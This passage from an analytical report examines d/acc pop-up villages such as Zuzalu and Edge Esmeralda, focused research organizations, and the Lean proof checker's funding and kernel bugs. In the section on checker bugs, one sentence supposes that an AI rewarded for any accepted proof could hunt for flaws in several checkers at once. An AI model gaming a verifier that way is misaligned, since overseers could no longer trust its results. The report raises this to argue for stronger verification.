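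The resort was normally expensive, but the organizers got a much lower price by renting a hundred apartments at once in the off-season. Buterin writes that subsidies let many people without much money attend. He does not name the donors or give a total.

The team picked 10 to 20 inviters from groups such as Ethereum developers, longevity researchers and European rationalists, a community interested in clear reasoning and often in risks from AI. It accepted most of the people the inviters suggested and shared an application form in a few communities. In Green Pill's *Let a Thousand Societies Bloom with Vitalik Buterin* (2026), a podcast interview, Buterin said he wanted to keep out people who would come mainly to promote a project or look for investments.

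The main subjects at Zuzalu were cryptography, longevity, AI and the founding of new cities. The Government of Montenegro (2023) sent speakers to a panel on blockchain and biotechnology in May, hoping to attract innovative companies. Residents organized much of the rest. Anyone could book the meeting room on a web page, and people started cooking groups, karaoke and morning plunges into the cold sea without asking the organizers.

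Buterin gave each subject its own week, which made it easier to bring in outside speakers. But he told the Charter Cities Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new cities with their own rules, that theme weeks were a poor way to learn. He said people heard a lot about cryptography in a few days and then forgot it. He would rather have held a class in each subject every week, as a college does.

### From one event to many

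The organizers held a second event, ZuConnect, in Istanbul that autumn, with about 300 full-time residents. At the end of 2023 Buterin decided against building one central community and encouraged people to start their own. The new communities included ShanHaiWoo in China, Aleph in Argentina, and Vitalia, a longevity village in Honduras that later split in two. Before Devcon in November 2024, Edge City counted six pop-up cities in Thailand alone.

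A grant program on Gitcoin helped some of the new events. CoinDesk's *Zuzalu, Vitalik Buterin-Led Retreat in Montenegro, Inspires Grants for 'Zu-Villages'* (2024) reported a matching pool of 250 ether, then worth about $590,000. A team could apply only if one of its members had been invited to Zuzalu and stayed for at least a week. A Gitcoin representative first told CoinDesk that Buterin was contributing a substantial amount, then said there was no record of it, so it is unclear who funded the pool.

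Gitcoin's *Zuzalu Q1-Events Round* (2024) lists 41 projects, including Edge City, and a funding pool of about $418,000. Gitcoin's *Zuzalu Q1-Tech Round* (2024) lists 33 projects and a pool of about $210,000. The pools average about $10,200 per event and $6,400 per technology project, which is enough to help with a venue deposit but not to pay a programmer for long.

The program used quadratic funding, in which a tiny gift can attract a larger sum from the matching pool, so donors had a good reason to spread their money around. In the technology round, 4,686 donors made 36,244 gifts, or nearly eight each, and the average gift was less than $2. The number of gifts is therefore a weak measure of how much anyone wanted a particular tool.

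### Edge City and its village in California

Janine Leger, who helped create Zuzalu, and Timour Kosters founded Edge City, which organizes month-long villages in several countries. In June 2024 they held Edge Esmeralda in Healdsburg, a California town of 11,000 people. They partnered with Devon Zuegel, who is building a permanent town called Esmeralda 15 minutes away. She used the month as a prototype to learn, before construction, what makes a good town square and how far people will walk to an event.

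About 1,300 people came, including 80 children. Timour Kosters writes in *Case Study* that only about 200 of them stayed for the whole month. The Healdsburg Tribune reported that the town's population grew by more than 5 percent on certain days, which is at least 550 people. So probably fewer than half of the 1,300 were there together on a typical day. Participants stayed in hotels and rented homes across the town, worked in two shared offices and met for dinner every night at a local restaurant.

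Tickets and partnerships paid for the event. Buterin has heard that Edge City now takes in more cash than it spends, which would make it unusual among the organizations that d/acc's backers support. But Edge City does not seem to have published accounts, and even if ticket sales exceeded costs in a given month, it might still have needed grants to start.

Edge City has since repeated the event each year. The organizers of Edge Esmeralda counted more than 850 residents from 66 countries in 2025. That would be a third fewer than in 2024 if they counted the same way, though "residents" may exclude short-term visitors. The 2025 program had 15 tracks and included a d/acc Week on privacy, defense and related subjects, which Aleksandra Smilek and Lou de K of the group NODES hosted. When the month ended, Kosters named Bhutan and Argentina as the next destinations in a note on Sculti, Kosters and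 colleagues' *Edge Esmeralda 2025* (2025). The third California village was scheduled for May 30 to June 27, 2026.

Edge City has also begun giving grants. In June 2025 the Edge Esmeralda newsletter announced five early-stage "Inflection" grantees in health, climate, biotechnology and materials. These fields overlap with d/acc, but Edge City did not choose defense as the theme.

### What people do there

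The best data on daily life come from the scheduling software. In *Infrastructuring Pop-Up Cities with "Social Layer"*, Ji and Hu (2025) studied five events whose participants used Social Layer, a shared calendar that Ji and Hu helped to design. Anyone can add a session by entering what it is and where and when it will take place. Others can see it on a timetable or map and say they plan to come.

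| Event | Days | Sessions | Organized by participants | People recorded | Average recorded attendance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShanHaiWoo, China, 2023 | 27 | 133 | 95% | 102 | 7 |
| muChiangmai, Thailand, 2023 | 47 | 118 | 39% | 120 | 5 |
| Edge Esmeralda, United States, 2024 | 28 | 554 | 73% | 582 | 9 |
| Aleph, Argentina, 2024 | 28 | 417 | 41% | 889 | 11 |
| Gathering of Tribe, Portugal, 2024 | 6 | 364 | 98% | 151 | 3 |

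Participants organized 1,106 of the 1,586 sessions, or 70 percent. Attendance was higher than the table shows because many people came without registering.

Zuegel gives a higher figure for Edge Esmeralda, saying that attendees organized 93 percent of 551 sessions and the organizing team 7 percent, or about 39. Ji and Hu attribute 149 sessions to official organizers. The difference of about 110 may be sessions by the experts whom the team had asked to lead tracks. Zuegel would count them as attendees, while Ji and Hu may have counted them as organizers. On either count, someone with a new tool could find a room and an audience within a day or two, which is an advantage over a conference that fixes its program months ahead.

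A count of sessions doesn't measure their value. At ShanHaiWoo, one resident invited people to arrange grains of rice on a table. Eight came, and one called it "utterly meaningless, yet deeply absorbing." A count gives that session the same weight as a day-long workshop on brain imaging at Edge Esmeralda.

An open calendar can also fill up too fast. Edge Esmeralda had about 20 sessions a day in 2024, and some participants felt overwhelmed. The organizers added a daily meeting to point out certain events. Kosters wants people to contribute in other ways, such as mentoring, and planned groups of 10 to 20 within the 2025 village. He also found that people who arrived in the fourth week struggled to join in because others had already settled into a routine.

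Ji and Hu designed the software and also took part in and helped facilitate several of the events, so they had good access but also a stake in the result. They did not interview people systematically afterward or check whether any collaboration lasted. Another researcher, Chance McAllister, has interviewed 103 pop-up participants. His findings could help fill this gap, but Leger and Kosters mention only the number of interviews in their *SEA Community Hub Proposal*, an application to run a space at Devcon.

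### Why a village might be a good testbed

In his 2025 essay, Buterin calls crypto communities "particularly appealing incubators and testbeds" for d/acc technologies that work on groups rather than individuals, including much of information defense and biological defense. He argues that people in crypto like to try new things and share d/acc's values, and that their communities do things together instead of only talking.

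His argument is strongest for tools that need many users at once. Suppose an app works only when two people who meet both have it. If a share *a* of the population uses it, it works for a share *a*² of random pairs. In a city where 1 percent of people have it, that is one pair in 10,000, so even an excellent app will seem useless. In a village of 200 where 80 percent have it, it works for 64 percent of pairs, so the developers can learn in a week whether the app is useful, which they might never learn in the city.

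A shared building offers a similar advantage. A hundred regular customers can ask a restaurant owner to install air filters, an improvement one person can't make alone. Buterin's team used the same approach at Zuzalu to persuade a restaurant to serve a special breakfast.

To support the claim, a tool should meet four conditions: residents used it early, their use improved it, people elsewhere adopted it, and it protects someone. Zupass comes closest to meeting all four.

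### Zupass

A team from 0xPARC, a foundation that works on advanced cryptography, built Zupass for Zuzalu. Each resident had a private key, which is a secret number, and a matching public key. The organizers kept a public list of the residents' public keys. A resident could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that she held the private key for one of the listed keys without revealing which one.

Zuzalu residents used Zupass to enter places, vote in polls and ask awkward questions anonymously on a small Twitter-like service. A message there could in principle have come from any of 200 people, but someone who mentioned her country and her work on longevity might have narrowed the possible authors to three or four.

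Buterin describes the first version of Zupass as clunky hackathon software. The team fixed it as people complained, and he thinks it soon became easier to use than many blockchain applications years older. At ZuConnect the developers added event tickets, private chat groups and an anonymous chat bot. According to Gitcoin's *Zuzalu and Pop-Up Cities* (2026), 0xPARC paid three full-time developers to maintain Zupass, and several communities outside the Zuzalu circle now use it. Leger and Kosters confirm that it was used at Devcon in 2024.

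This is good evidence that a village can improve a tool quickly, but weaker evidence that the tool will spread. Devcon attracts the same kind of people as Zuzalu did, and someone who works on zero-knowledge proofs will put up with a confusing screen that would stop a patient in a clinic from using the tool. 0xPARC might also have built something similar without Zuzalu, though probably with slower feedback.

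Buterin thought Zuzalu was too small to need much of what Zupass offered. In a community of 200, people recognize each other's faces, so a formal identity system adds little. The privacy protection matters more in a country where a government or company could track every vote and purchase, and using Zupass at Zuzalu didn't test how it would hold up against such an opponent.

### Cursive and other tools

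Cursive helps people discover what they have in common. It uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer do calculations on data it can't read. In a simple version, two people encrypt lists of their interests, the computer finds the overlap without seeing either list, and the two people decrypt only the overlap. Someone could learn that a new acquaintance also works on vaccines without learning anything about that person's health or politics.

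People used Cursive at Edge City's 2024 village in Chiang Mai, Thailand, and Leger and Kosters planned to show it at Devcon. Cursive is well suited to a village of strangers who want to meet each other. But Buterin mentions it only in a picture caption and doesn't say how many people tried it or found a match. The same method could one day let hospitals compare patient records without sharing them, a use much closer to biological defense than helping people make friends.

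Gitcoin also credits Zuzalu with Daimo, a payments app whose developers had noticed that nobody there used cryptocurrency for everyday purchases. "Nobody" is a slight exaggeration, because Buterin says many residents paid a local delivery business in stablecoins. Daimo shows that living together can reveal a problem worth solving, but cheap payments aren't a defensive technology.

At Edge Esmeralda, Nick Foley and Anson Yu led a group that built a pavilion out of solar panels in a burned redwood forest. Donations at a night market held there paid for 350 new trees. A structure that supplies its own power has some use in an emergency, so the pavilion is a small example of what Buterin calls physical defense. People could also finish a project like this in a few weeks with the materials to hand.

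Gitcoin, which runs grant programs for this community, writes that people conceived, built or expanded "hundreds of projects" at Zuzalu and its successors in the first year, but it does not list them. It admits that measuring impact "beyond anecdote" remains an open challenge. Kosters, Leger and two other speakers held a Devcon workshop called *Building Pop-up Villages that Accelerate Real World Crypto Adoption* (Kosters, Sun and colleagues, 2024). Crypto adoption is a different measure of success, and a village could do very well by it without producing any defensive tools.

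### Health experiments and the missing clean-air trial

Buterin's main health experiment was breakfast. The entrepreneur Bryan Johnson follows a strict and expensive regime that he hopes will slow aging, and the Zuzalu team adapted his menu to a budget of $15 per person per day. Buterin reports progress but says they fell short of their goal, a cheaper and quicker version of the whole regime. He blames a lack of full-time champions, since nobody kept the food effort going the way someone kept up the cold plunges every morning.

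Kosters writes that people left Edge Esmeralda feeling healthier, and considers this proof that small changes in surroundings can improve well-being. The evidence is weak, since he gives no measurements of anyone's health and many people would feel better after a month of hiking, company and good food. In 2026 Edge Esmeralda offered a running club, yoga, sauna and gym discounts. These may well be good for people, but researchers will learn nothing new from them unless someone compares the results with those of a similar group elsewhere.

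Clean air would be a better test of Buterin's claim, because it protects everyone in a room and he has funded a lot of research on it. But none of these events appears to have run a trial of air filters, ultraviolet lamps or virus sensors.

One reason may be that a village is too small to show whether such equipment prevents illness. Suppose 20 percent of residents would catch a cold in a month, and filters would cut this to 15 percent. With 100 people in filtered buildings and 100 in ordinary ones, the organizers would expect 15 colds and 20 colds, but chance could easily produce or hide a difference that small. They would need about 900 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect at the usual level of statistical significance. They would need more if people moved between the buildings or infected each other at dinner.

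Builders could use a village to answer more modest questions, such as whether people leave a noisy machine switched on. A week in a shared office would have shown how long people could stand the noise of the prototype behind Varro's air monitor. Builders could also test whether residents would open the windows, put on masks or ignore the warning if the monitor detected a virus. Small groups can give useful answers to these questions, and such tests would be close to what Zuzalu did for Zupass.

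### d/acc Discovery Day

The first large event devoted to d/acc took place in Bangkok on November 14, 2024, during Devcon. The Ethereum Foundation (2024) listed Buterin and Vincent Weisser among the event's leaders. The talks covered crypto security, public knowledge, biological defense, neurotechnology and longevity, decentralized AI, and physical resilience.

Many of the talks were short. Devcon's *Biometric proof of personhood verification in Worldcoin* had eight minutes to cover a system that uses a person's body to prove that an account belongs to a unique human. Such a system could protect online discussions from large numbers of bots, but it also requires people to trust whoever makes and runs the scanner, so it tests how much centralization d/acc can accept. Devcon's *A d/acc vision for decentralized ai* had ten minutes, and its speaker had started the AI company Prime Intellect.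 The same day included two talks on the brain, Devcon's *Neurotech* (2024) and *Reading Before Writing* (2024). The day ended with *d/acc closing panel*, a half-hour discussion between Buterin, Hanson and Dourado (2024). Robin Hanson is an economist known for his work on prediction markets, and Eli Dourado had helped run a weekend on robotics, aerospace and energy at Edge Esmeralda that June.

Buterin was most impressed that people at the d/acc day seemed to enjoy learning about work very different from their own. He contrasted this with the operas he had to watch at school, which he knew he was supposed to appreciate but found boring. He concluded that d/acc was bringing together a broad coalition, and that this alone showed the value of the idea.

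That conclusion is too strong. People who choose to spend a day on d/acc are likely to find it interesting, and eight minutes can make someone curious but isn't enough to start a project. A vaccine researcher and a cryptographer who met there and later built something together would be much better evidence. Buterin doesn't mention any such pair, though he was writing less than two months afterward.

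A smaller d/acc event, Alt+'24 (2024), had already tried a slower format. It ran from November 4 to 8 in Edge City's village in Chiang Mai as an "unconference", a meeting whose participants set most of the program. The organizers planned few official talks during the day and longer discussions in a shared house in the evening. Participants could follow up with each other over breakfast and then travel to Bangkok for the talks there. The d/acc Week in California the next summer was also part of a longer stay.

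### Cost and selection

Two and a half years after Zuzalu, Buterin wrote in *Let a thousand societies bloom* (2025) that a gathering of about 200 people lasting one to two months was still an excellent choice. A group of that size is large enough to form smaller circles, and over two months people stop treating the place as a break from their lives. He recommends "a college at 25% intensity", with agreed hours and days when nothing happens.

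He also notes that Edge City "is not cheap to attend". Short rentals cost more than long ones, and organizers who are new to a town are easy to overcharge. Besides buying a ticket, most people have to leave a job or family for weeks. About a third of Zuzalu's residents were digital nomads, who work online and move from place to place, and the few families with children stayed only for a few days. Edge Esmeralda did much better at attracting families, with 80 children attending.

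Subsidized lodging doesn't help people who never hear about the event. Buterin admits that even the poorer guests at Zuzalu were "quite elite" in their connections. For 2026, Edge City let readers of *Supernuclear*, a newsletter about communal living, skip the application and gave them 20 percent off. This is an ordinary way to sell tickets, but it favors people in communities already friendly with Edge City.

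Buterin replies that a good mixture doesn't have to represent all of humanity. He wanted to connect groups that would otherwise ignore each other, and no more than a third of Zuzalu's residents came from any one country. This is a reasonable defense of a meeting place for builders, but a less convincing one of a testbed. Older and sick people most need a defense against disease, and young, healthy programmers may tolerate a tool that those people can't use.

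Organizers have also struggled to involve local people. Edge Esmeralda's organizers invited the managers of two nearby towns to speak, and residents of Healdsburg offered history walks and art classes. Yet the Tribune's reporter thought many locals barely noticed the visitors. Buterin now believes that organizers have to return to the same place for years, as Edge City has done in Healdsburg, and contact people from the host country who live abroad.

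### From pop-ups to permanent places

Buterin's main worry is that pop-up cities are turning into ordinary conferences. He has seen them become shorter, less ambitious and more alike. Two of the original aims, new forms of government and legal independence, have mostly disappeared. He doesn't think this is anyone's fault. Residents who dislike how someone runs a 30-day village can start their own next time, so they have little need for a constitution, and no government would rewrite its laws for a group that leaves in a month.

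A short stay also limits what people can build. Buterin admires ShanHaiWoo for trying to create a distinctive culture, but noticed that its decorations were paper and cardboard, because nothing else made sense for a 40-day stay. He now favors permanent hubs and names several existing ones, including Frontier Tower, Crecimiento and two run by 4seas in Chiang Mai. Foresight's Nodes are a similar idea, but also provide grants. Pop-up events can rent space inside such hubs instead of finding a new venue each time.

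A hub that values resilience could have its own farm, solar panels and batteries, and one that values security could use hardware that outsiders can inspect. Buterin also fears that hubs will end up as "glorified coworkingspaces". Hubs need enough people as well. When he visited Próspera, a semi-independent zone in Honduras with about 100 residents, he found little within walking distance besides one restaurant. A hub inside an existing city avoids this problem because its residents can use the city's shops and hospitals.

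Buterin includes air quality among the things that people can improve only by changing a whole environment together. A permanent hub could test whether filtering the air reduces illness by switching its filters on and off in alternate months over several winters and recording who fell ill. A few hubs that pooled their results might reach a sample size that a single summer village can't.

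## Focused research organizations for shared defensive tools

Some shared tools take 20 engineers five years to build and have no paying customer at the end. Focused research organizations (FROs) build such tools, then shut down or hand the tools over. A month in a pop-up village is too short for most engineering, and Foresight's grants rarely cover one engineer's salary for a year.

The idea of FROs is three years older than Buterin's essay, and most FROs did not begin as d/acc projects. They map brains, measure proteins or model the ocean. The Lean FRO has the most direct defensive use, because its software checks proofs, including proofs that other programs do what they should. E11 Bio, which maps brains, counts as defensive mainly for people who accept Foresight's argument about brain emulation.

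### Too much engineering for a university, too little profit for a company

The idea for focused research organizations came out of failed attempts to start large brain-mapping projects. Adam Marblestone told MIT that these attempts had convinced him and his colleagues, including Samuel Rodriques, that medium-sized teams building scientific infrastructure lacked support. In *Focused Research Organizations to Accelerate Science, Technology, and Medicine*, a memo for the next US administration, Rodriques and Marblestone (2020) attributed the problem to incentives. They argued that universities discourage systematic teamwork by rewarding individual credit, while companies reward teamwork but not on public goods.

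They proposed FROs for problems that need more coordinated engineering than a university can organize and that benefit society in ways industry can't quickly charge for. Each would have a chief executive, a full-time staff and $25 million to $75 million over five to seven years. That budget is about ten times a typical academic grant, and close to what a hardware startup needs to prove that a new technology works. *Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups*, a later *Nature* article by Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues, gave a range of $20 million to $100 million over about five years, according to the version reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, which Marblestone and Gamick wrote after four years of running FROs, described projects lasting three to seven years, with 10 to 30 staff and budgets of $20 million to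 $50 million.

The founding texts called for fixed milestones, such as a tenfold improvement in the resolution of a measuring system. Early proposals were modeled on the contracts of DARPA, the US military's research agency, which set numerical targets years ahead. Marblestone and Gamick found that research did not follow such schedules. They now advise teams to keep one long-term aim, revise the nearer goals several times a year, and set "go/no-go" points at which bad results would justify abandoning the project. This is sensible, but it also lets a team replace a target it has missed, and outsiders can notice only if the team publishes its old plans.

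The 2020 memo ruled out renewal except in exceptional cases, to keep FROs from drifting from their purpose as they aged. Each FRO's team should release its inventions or license them to others. Marblestone and Gamick ask each FRO to plan early for its tool to pass to a permanent foundation, a government or a company.

### One proof checker and three ways to pay for it

The Lean FRO maintains the Lean software, and universities and companies also work on it. This shared work shows how the focused research organization model differs from a grant or a startup.

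Carnegie Mellon University has a three-year, $6.6 million grant for an institute on computer-aided mathematics, according to the National Science Foundation's *Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics*. The grant can fund events and new research, but it would be a poor way to rebuild Lean's compiler, which turns programs into something a computer can run. A student can't easily publish a paper on making an existing compiler more reliable, and will graduate in a few years.

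A startup developing Lean would have to charge for it or keep the best version for itself, although it could hire good compiler engineers and several AI startups already build on Lean. Either choice would be especially damaging for Lean because many of its contributors would have less reason to give their work to a company's private product. More than 750 people have contributed over 270,000 proved theorems, the Lean FRO (2026) reported in a June talk.

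The FRO can pay engineers to do the dull work and give away the result. One donation allows a rough estimate of its cost. *The State of Lean* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Alex Gerko, founder of the trading firm XTX Markets, gave the FRO $5 million for a three-year project with five engineers. If the gift covers nothing else, each engineer costs about $333,000 a year. At that rate, the FRO's 20 engineers cost about $6.7 million a year, or $33 million over five years, which is in the middle of the usual range for an FRO.

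| | University grant | Startup | FRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money per year | $2.2 million, as at Carnegie Mellon | Whatever investors expect to multiply | About $6.7 million |
| What brings in more money | Papers and new ideas | Sales | Progress that satisfies donors |
| Who can use the result | Anyone, if somebody maintains it | Customers | Anyone |
| When the money ends | Students and staff move on | The company closes or finds a buyer | A foundation, government or company takes over |

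Lean fits the table less neatly because a large company paid for the risky early years of this public good. Leonardo de Moura started it at Microsoft Research in 2013. The FRO began a decade later, when Lean had users and needed a bigger team.

### Convergent Research

Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research in 2021 to find, launch and support FROs. It says it had launched ten in the United States and two in the United Kingdom by April 2026 (Convergent Research, 2026). It sits on their boards and handles much of their administration.

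Convergent Research's *About us* reports almost $400 million from more than 30 funders since 2021. Split evenly among the ten US teams, that would be almost $40 million each, before Convergent's own costs. Its tax filings show less, with revenue of about $184 million over three years: $11.3 million in 2022 (ProPublica's *Convergent Research Inc*), $100.2 million in 2023 (Intellispect's *Convergent Research Inc*) and $72.4 million in 2024 (Granted AI's *Convergent Research Inc*). The larger figure probably includes later gifts and unpaid pledges.

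The funders include several that also support defensive technology or AI safety: the Foresight Institute, Protocol Labs, Halcyon Futures, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Eric and Wendy Schmidt, the OpenAI Foundation and two US government agencies have also contributed. Neither Balvi nor Kanro is listed, though one donor is anonymous.

The projects listed on Convergent Research's website show how little of this money went to defense as such. Cultivarium studies unusual microbes, Dragonfly observes faint structures between galaxies, and [C]Worthy builds tools to measure how well the ocean can store carbon. Forest Neurotech, like Openwater, works on ultrasound for the brain. That work would fit Buterin's broad "thrive" category, as would several of the other projects.

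### What Lean can prove about software

Programmers usually test a program by running it on many examples, but a proof can cover every possible input. The programmer writes down exactly what the program should do, and a person or an AI writes a proof that it always does so. Lean's kernel, about 8,000 lines of code, checks each step, so nobody has to trust the proof's author if the kernel is correct.

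In one demonstration, an AI rewrote zlib, a widely used file-compression program, and proved in Lean that compressing any data up to a size limit with the new version and then decompressing it gives back the original.

In April 2026 kirancodes.me published an attempt to break the verified program. According to a passage quoted on jmason.ie (2026), 105 million runs found no memory errors, which attackers often exploit, in the verified code. The test did find two bugs that the proofs did not cover. The first was that the program accepted the size stated in a file without checking it, which no theorem required it to do, so a malicious file could make it crash. The second was in Lean's runtime, the code that every compiled Lean program relies on, and a malicious ZIP file of 156 bytes could trigger it.

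This is good evidence for verification. The proof removed the errors it covered, but attackers could still look for a missing requirement or a flaw in the layers below. Buterin's "full stack" of secure hardware and software is a response to the same problem.

Large companies already use Lean for security and privacy. A data-sharing service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) adds random noise to statistics so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's record is included. Small faults in the noise can ruin this protection, so AWS uses a version verified with more than 12,000 lines of Lean proof. It is also more than twice as fast as a common alternative on one of its main tasks. Microsoft is verifying its core cryptographic library. The Lean FRO, the messaging service Signal and the Beneficial AI Foundation have started Signal Shot, an attempt to verify Signal's protocol and the code that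 implements it.

Of these, Signal Shot is closest to d/acc because it would protect private messages without requiring users to trust a central authority, but it is unfinished. The AWS service is stronger evidence because it is in use, though the Lean FRO doesn't report how many leaks or attacks verification prevented.

AI is speeding up such work. Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, used Claude to help verify a safety check in Move, a language for blockchain programs. He finished 39,000 lines in 27 working days and estimated that he would have needed five or six months without AI, about four times as long. He still had to find the new proof strategies himself.

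### Lean and AI-generated mathematics

Lean also lets people accept a proof from an AI without reading every line, though they still need to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. The Lean FRO has started a registry called Palomar, which checks submitted results and publishes the exact statement of each. In another project, Tau Ceti, mathematicians choose the goals, AI agents write the proofs, and AI reviewers judge them.

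This use is harder to call defensive. A reliable checker protects people from convincing mistakes, but AI developers can also use it to tell right answers from wrong ones automatically and so train stronger models. The FRO welcomes this, and in its talk it recommends compact proofs partly because they make better training data. A donor worried that AI is advancing too fast might support Signal Shot but feel uneasy about the rest.

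### How much of its plan the Lean FRO delivered

The Lean FRO began in July 2023 with a five-year mission, according to Convergent Research's *Lean FRO*. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) reports that Simons Foundation International gave it $5 million early on. In 2025, Alex Gerko gave $5 million to the FRO and another $5 million to Mathlib, the shared library of theorems, according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Lean FRO and Mathlib receive $10M from XTX Markets Founder Alex Gerko*. The two gifts to the FRO itself would cover about 18 months of its estimated spending. The Sloan Foundation and Richard Merkin have also given money.

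Lean's editor software had more than 250,000 installations by June 2026. The number of users is lower, because one person can install it on two computers. More than 9,000 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub depended on Lean.

The Lean FRO publishes its roadmaps, so anyone can compare its promises with its results. For the year to July 2026, it promised a near-final standard library, a code formatter, a compiler that would manage memory more efficiently, and software for writing documents that combine proofs with ordinary text. The document software now works. The next roadmap, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027, still lists the formatter as something to ship, describes only parts of the library as nearing completion, and postpones building the compiler improvements until 2027.

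Such delays are common in software, and the FRO did finish other large jobs. It replaced the old compiler in 2025 and released a tool that automates many routine proof steps. It now plans six months at a time because its field changes quickly, as Marblestone and Gamick would advise.

A better measure of success would be how much work it takes to verify a program. The Lean FRO tried something like this in its first year with an "overhead factor", but could not calculate it reliably. It was able to count users, which rose by 49 percent, software packages, which rose by 372 percent, and university courses, which rose by 89 percent. These counts measure how widely Lean is used, but not whether verification has become easier.

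### Bugs in the checker

A proof checker protects people only while it is correct. On July 22, 2026, Lean FRO fixed a bug in Lean's kernel that could let a malicious program pass off any statement as a theorem. Patrick Hulin had found the bug with the help of an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). People who followed the recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs were safe.

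A worse bug surfaced six days later. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledged that it worked even against that procedure. Someone had just published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about number sequences. De Moura submitted a fix on the day the bug was reported. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, noted that the project had no private channel for reporting such flaws, so attackers could learn of one as soon as the developers did.

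In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed that Lean accepted a few lines of nonsense as a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The flaw was in a function for cutting up text, not in the kernel, but the user saw the same check marks as for a valid proof.

De Moura's answer to such bugs is "Don't trust us. Verify." Lean can export a proof so that other people's checkers can examine it too. This decentralization means that no single team has to be right. If two independent checkers each missed one false proof in 1,000, together they would miss only one in a million.

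But that calculation assumes errors are accidental. Ramana Kumar, who discovered the July 28 bug, also showed that a single false proof could exploit a flaw in Lean and a different flaw in a second checker, nanoda. Someone who wants to cheat, or an AI whose training rewards it for any proof the checkers accept, can search for weaknesses in both. The FRO now plans to make checking with several kernels a routine command, and to pay for more independent kernels.

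### Who pays after 2028

The bugs show that proof checkers need ongoing maintenance. But the Sloan Foundation, one of Lean's funders, describes an FRO as working on its challenge for a few years "before disbanding".

The Lean FRO's five-year term ends in mid-2028. In its plan for 2024–25, it intended to become a foundation like those behind Linux and the programming language Rust, which collect dues from companies. Its current roadmap does not mention that plan or any other source of money after the term ends.

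Keeping just five engineers would cost about $1.7 million a year at the rate estimated earlier. An endowment that paid out 4 percent a year would need about $42 million to cover that, more than the FRO's estimated five-year budget. Or 17 companies could each pay $100,000 a year. This is realistic because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all use Lean, and Amazon already employs de Moura. But each company would prefer that the others pay, and those that did pay might care more about the features they want than about a hobbyist's independent checker.

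Less fashionable software has struggled to raise much smaller sums. OpenRefine, a free tool for cleaning up data, needs $140,000 to $160,000 a year for one general developer. OpenRefine's *2026 Funding Update and Budget Direction* (2026) reports that raising this money is increasingly unlikely, because funders prefer defined projects with milestones to long-term maintenance. A commenter on René de Cotret's *Haskell Foundation 2026 Update* (2026) understood that the foundation, which supports the Haskell programming language, would have one half-time fundraiser and leave its infrastructure to volunteers. Lean has richer users than OpenRefine or Haskell, but the same preference for new work could leave it with money for features and none for repairs.

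### E11 Bio and the cost of mapping a brain

E11 Bio began in 2022 as one of the first FROs, according to E11 Bio's *Focused Research Organization*. E11 Bio aims to make mapping the connections between neurons a hundred times cheaper.

Much of the cost comes from tracing neurons through stacks of images. A neuron's branches are extremely thin and tangled with thousands of others, so software often loses a branch or jumps to its neighbor, and people must correct the mistakes. According to a job advertisement on Hirebase, E11 Bio gives neurons molecular "barcodes", photographs the tissue repeatedly to read them, and uses software to reconstruct the cells.

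If each neuron contains a random subset of ten possible marker molecules, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations. When the software loses track of a branch and finds two candidates on the other side of the gap, the wrong one has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of carrying the same barcode as the branch. With 20 markers, the chance falls to about one in a million. Real barcodes would distinguish neurons less reliably, because some markers will be faint and neurons may not pick them up evenly.

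The hundredfold reduction is still a target, and in autumn 2025 Marblestone and Gamick described the imaging system as under construction. They credited the Parallel Squared Technology Institute, another Convergent FRO, with methods that let researchers analyze the proteins in nearly 30 times as many samples at once. E11 Bio would show a comparable result by finishing a map and reporting its full cost, including the hours people spent correcting it.

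Cheaper brain maps would serve defense in Foresight's sense only if researchers could turn them into a working emulation in time. A wiring diagram alone doesn't record how strong each connection is or how it changes as the animal learns. E11 Bio is better described as a neuroscience project with a possible defensive use.

### Biosecurity and secure hardware

None of Convergent's 12 FROs works mainly on pandemics or secure chips. Imprint comes closest to biosecurity. It reads the immune system's record of past infections and other exposures to look for hidden causes of chronic disease. This work overlaps with Buterin's interest in long Covid, but it would not detect or stop an outbreak.

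A secure hardware project came closer to becoming an FRO. Convergent and ARIA, the British research agency that Clifford then chaired, received nearly 100 applications for new British FROs and chose five teams for a six-month residency. One team was developing hardware to help govern AI. Such hardware might, for instance, let a country prove that it was keeping to an agreement on AI training without revealing its models. ARIA announced the first two organizations in April 2026, and the hardware project was not one of them.

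The gap is surprising because defensive tools often fit the model well. A shared collection of tests for airborne virus sensors would need careful engineering and would help every manufacturer, but no single one would have much reason to pay for it. *A New Model for Science* (2022), from the British think tank The Entrepreneurs Network, named biosecurity among the fields that needed new kinds of scientific institution. Marblestone and Gamick wrote in 2025 that Convergent was investigating biosecurity, cybersecurity and the control of AI systems.

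### Government money

Rodriques and Marblestone originally wanted the US government to spend about $1 billion on 16 FROs. Private donors funded FROs first, and governments have followed more slowly.

According to *Designing organisations for unsolved problems* (2026), published by ARIA, ARIA gave £14 million to Meridial, which is building a microscope to track connections in living brains, and £7 million to Echo Labs, which wants to forecast the condition of ecosystems the way meteorologists forecast weather. Echo Labs is arguably defensive because it could give early warning of ecological collapse. Its award is well below the usual budget for an FRO, but both awards are only initial. A separate British program supports Bind Research, which studies proteins that are hard to target with drugs.

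The US National Science Foundation has planned a pilot called Tech Labs, worth up to $1 billion, for independent research organizations. The Federation of American Scientists, which published the 2020 memo, describes the pilot as a descendant of it in *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*. The White House's AI Action Plan also recommended long-term agreements with FROs to speed up AI and the science that uses it. Both are reasons to expect more FROs, though the new ones won't necessarily build defensive tools.

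Governments could also solve the problem of upkeep, since they already maintain public goods, such as weather records, for decades at a time. A program that pays only to launch tools would create more tools that need an organization to maintain them five years later.

### A few people choose the problems

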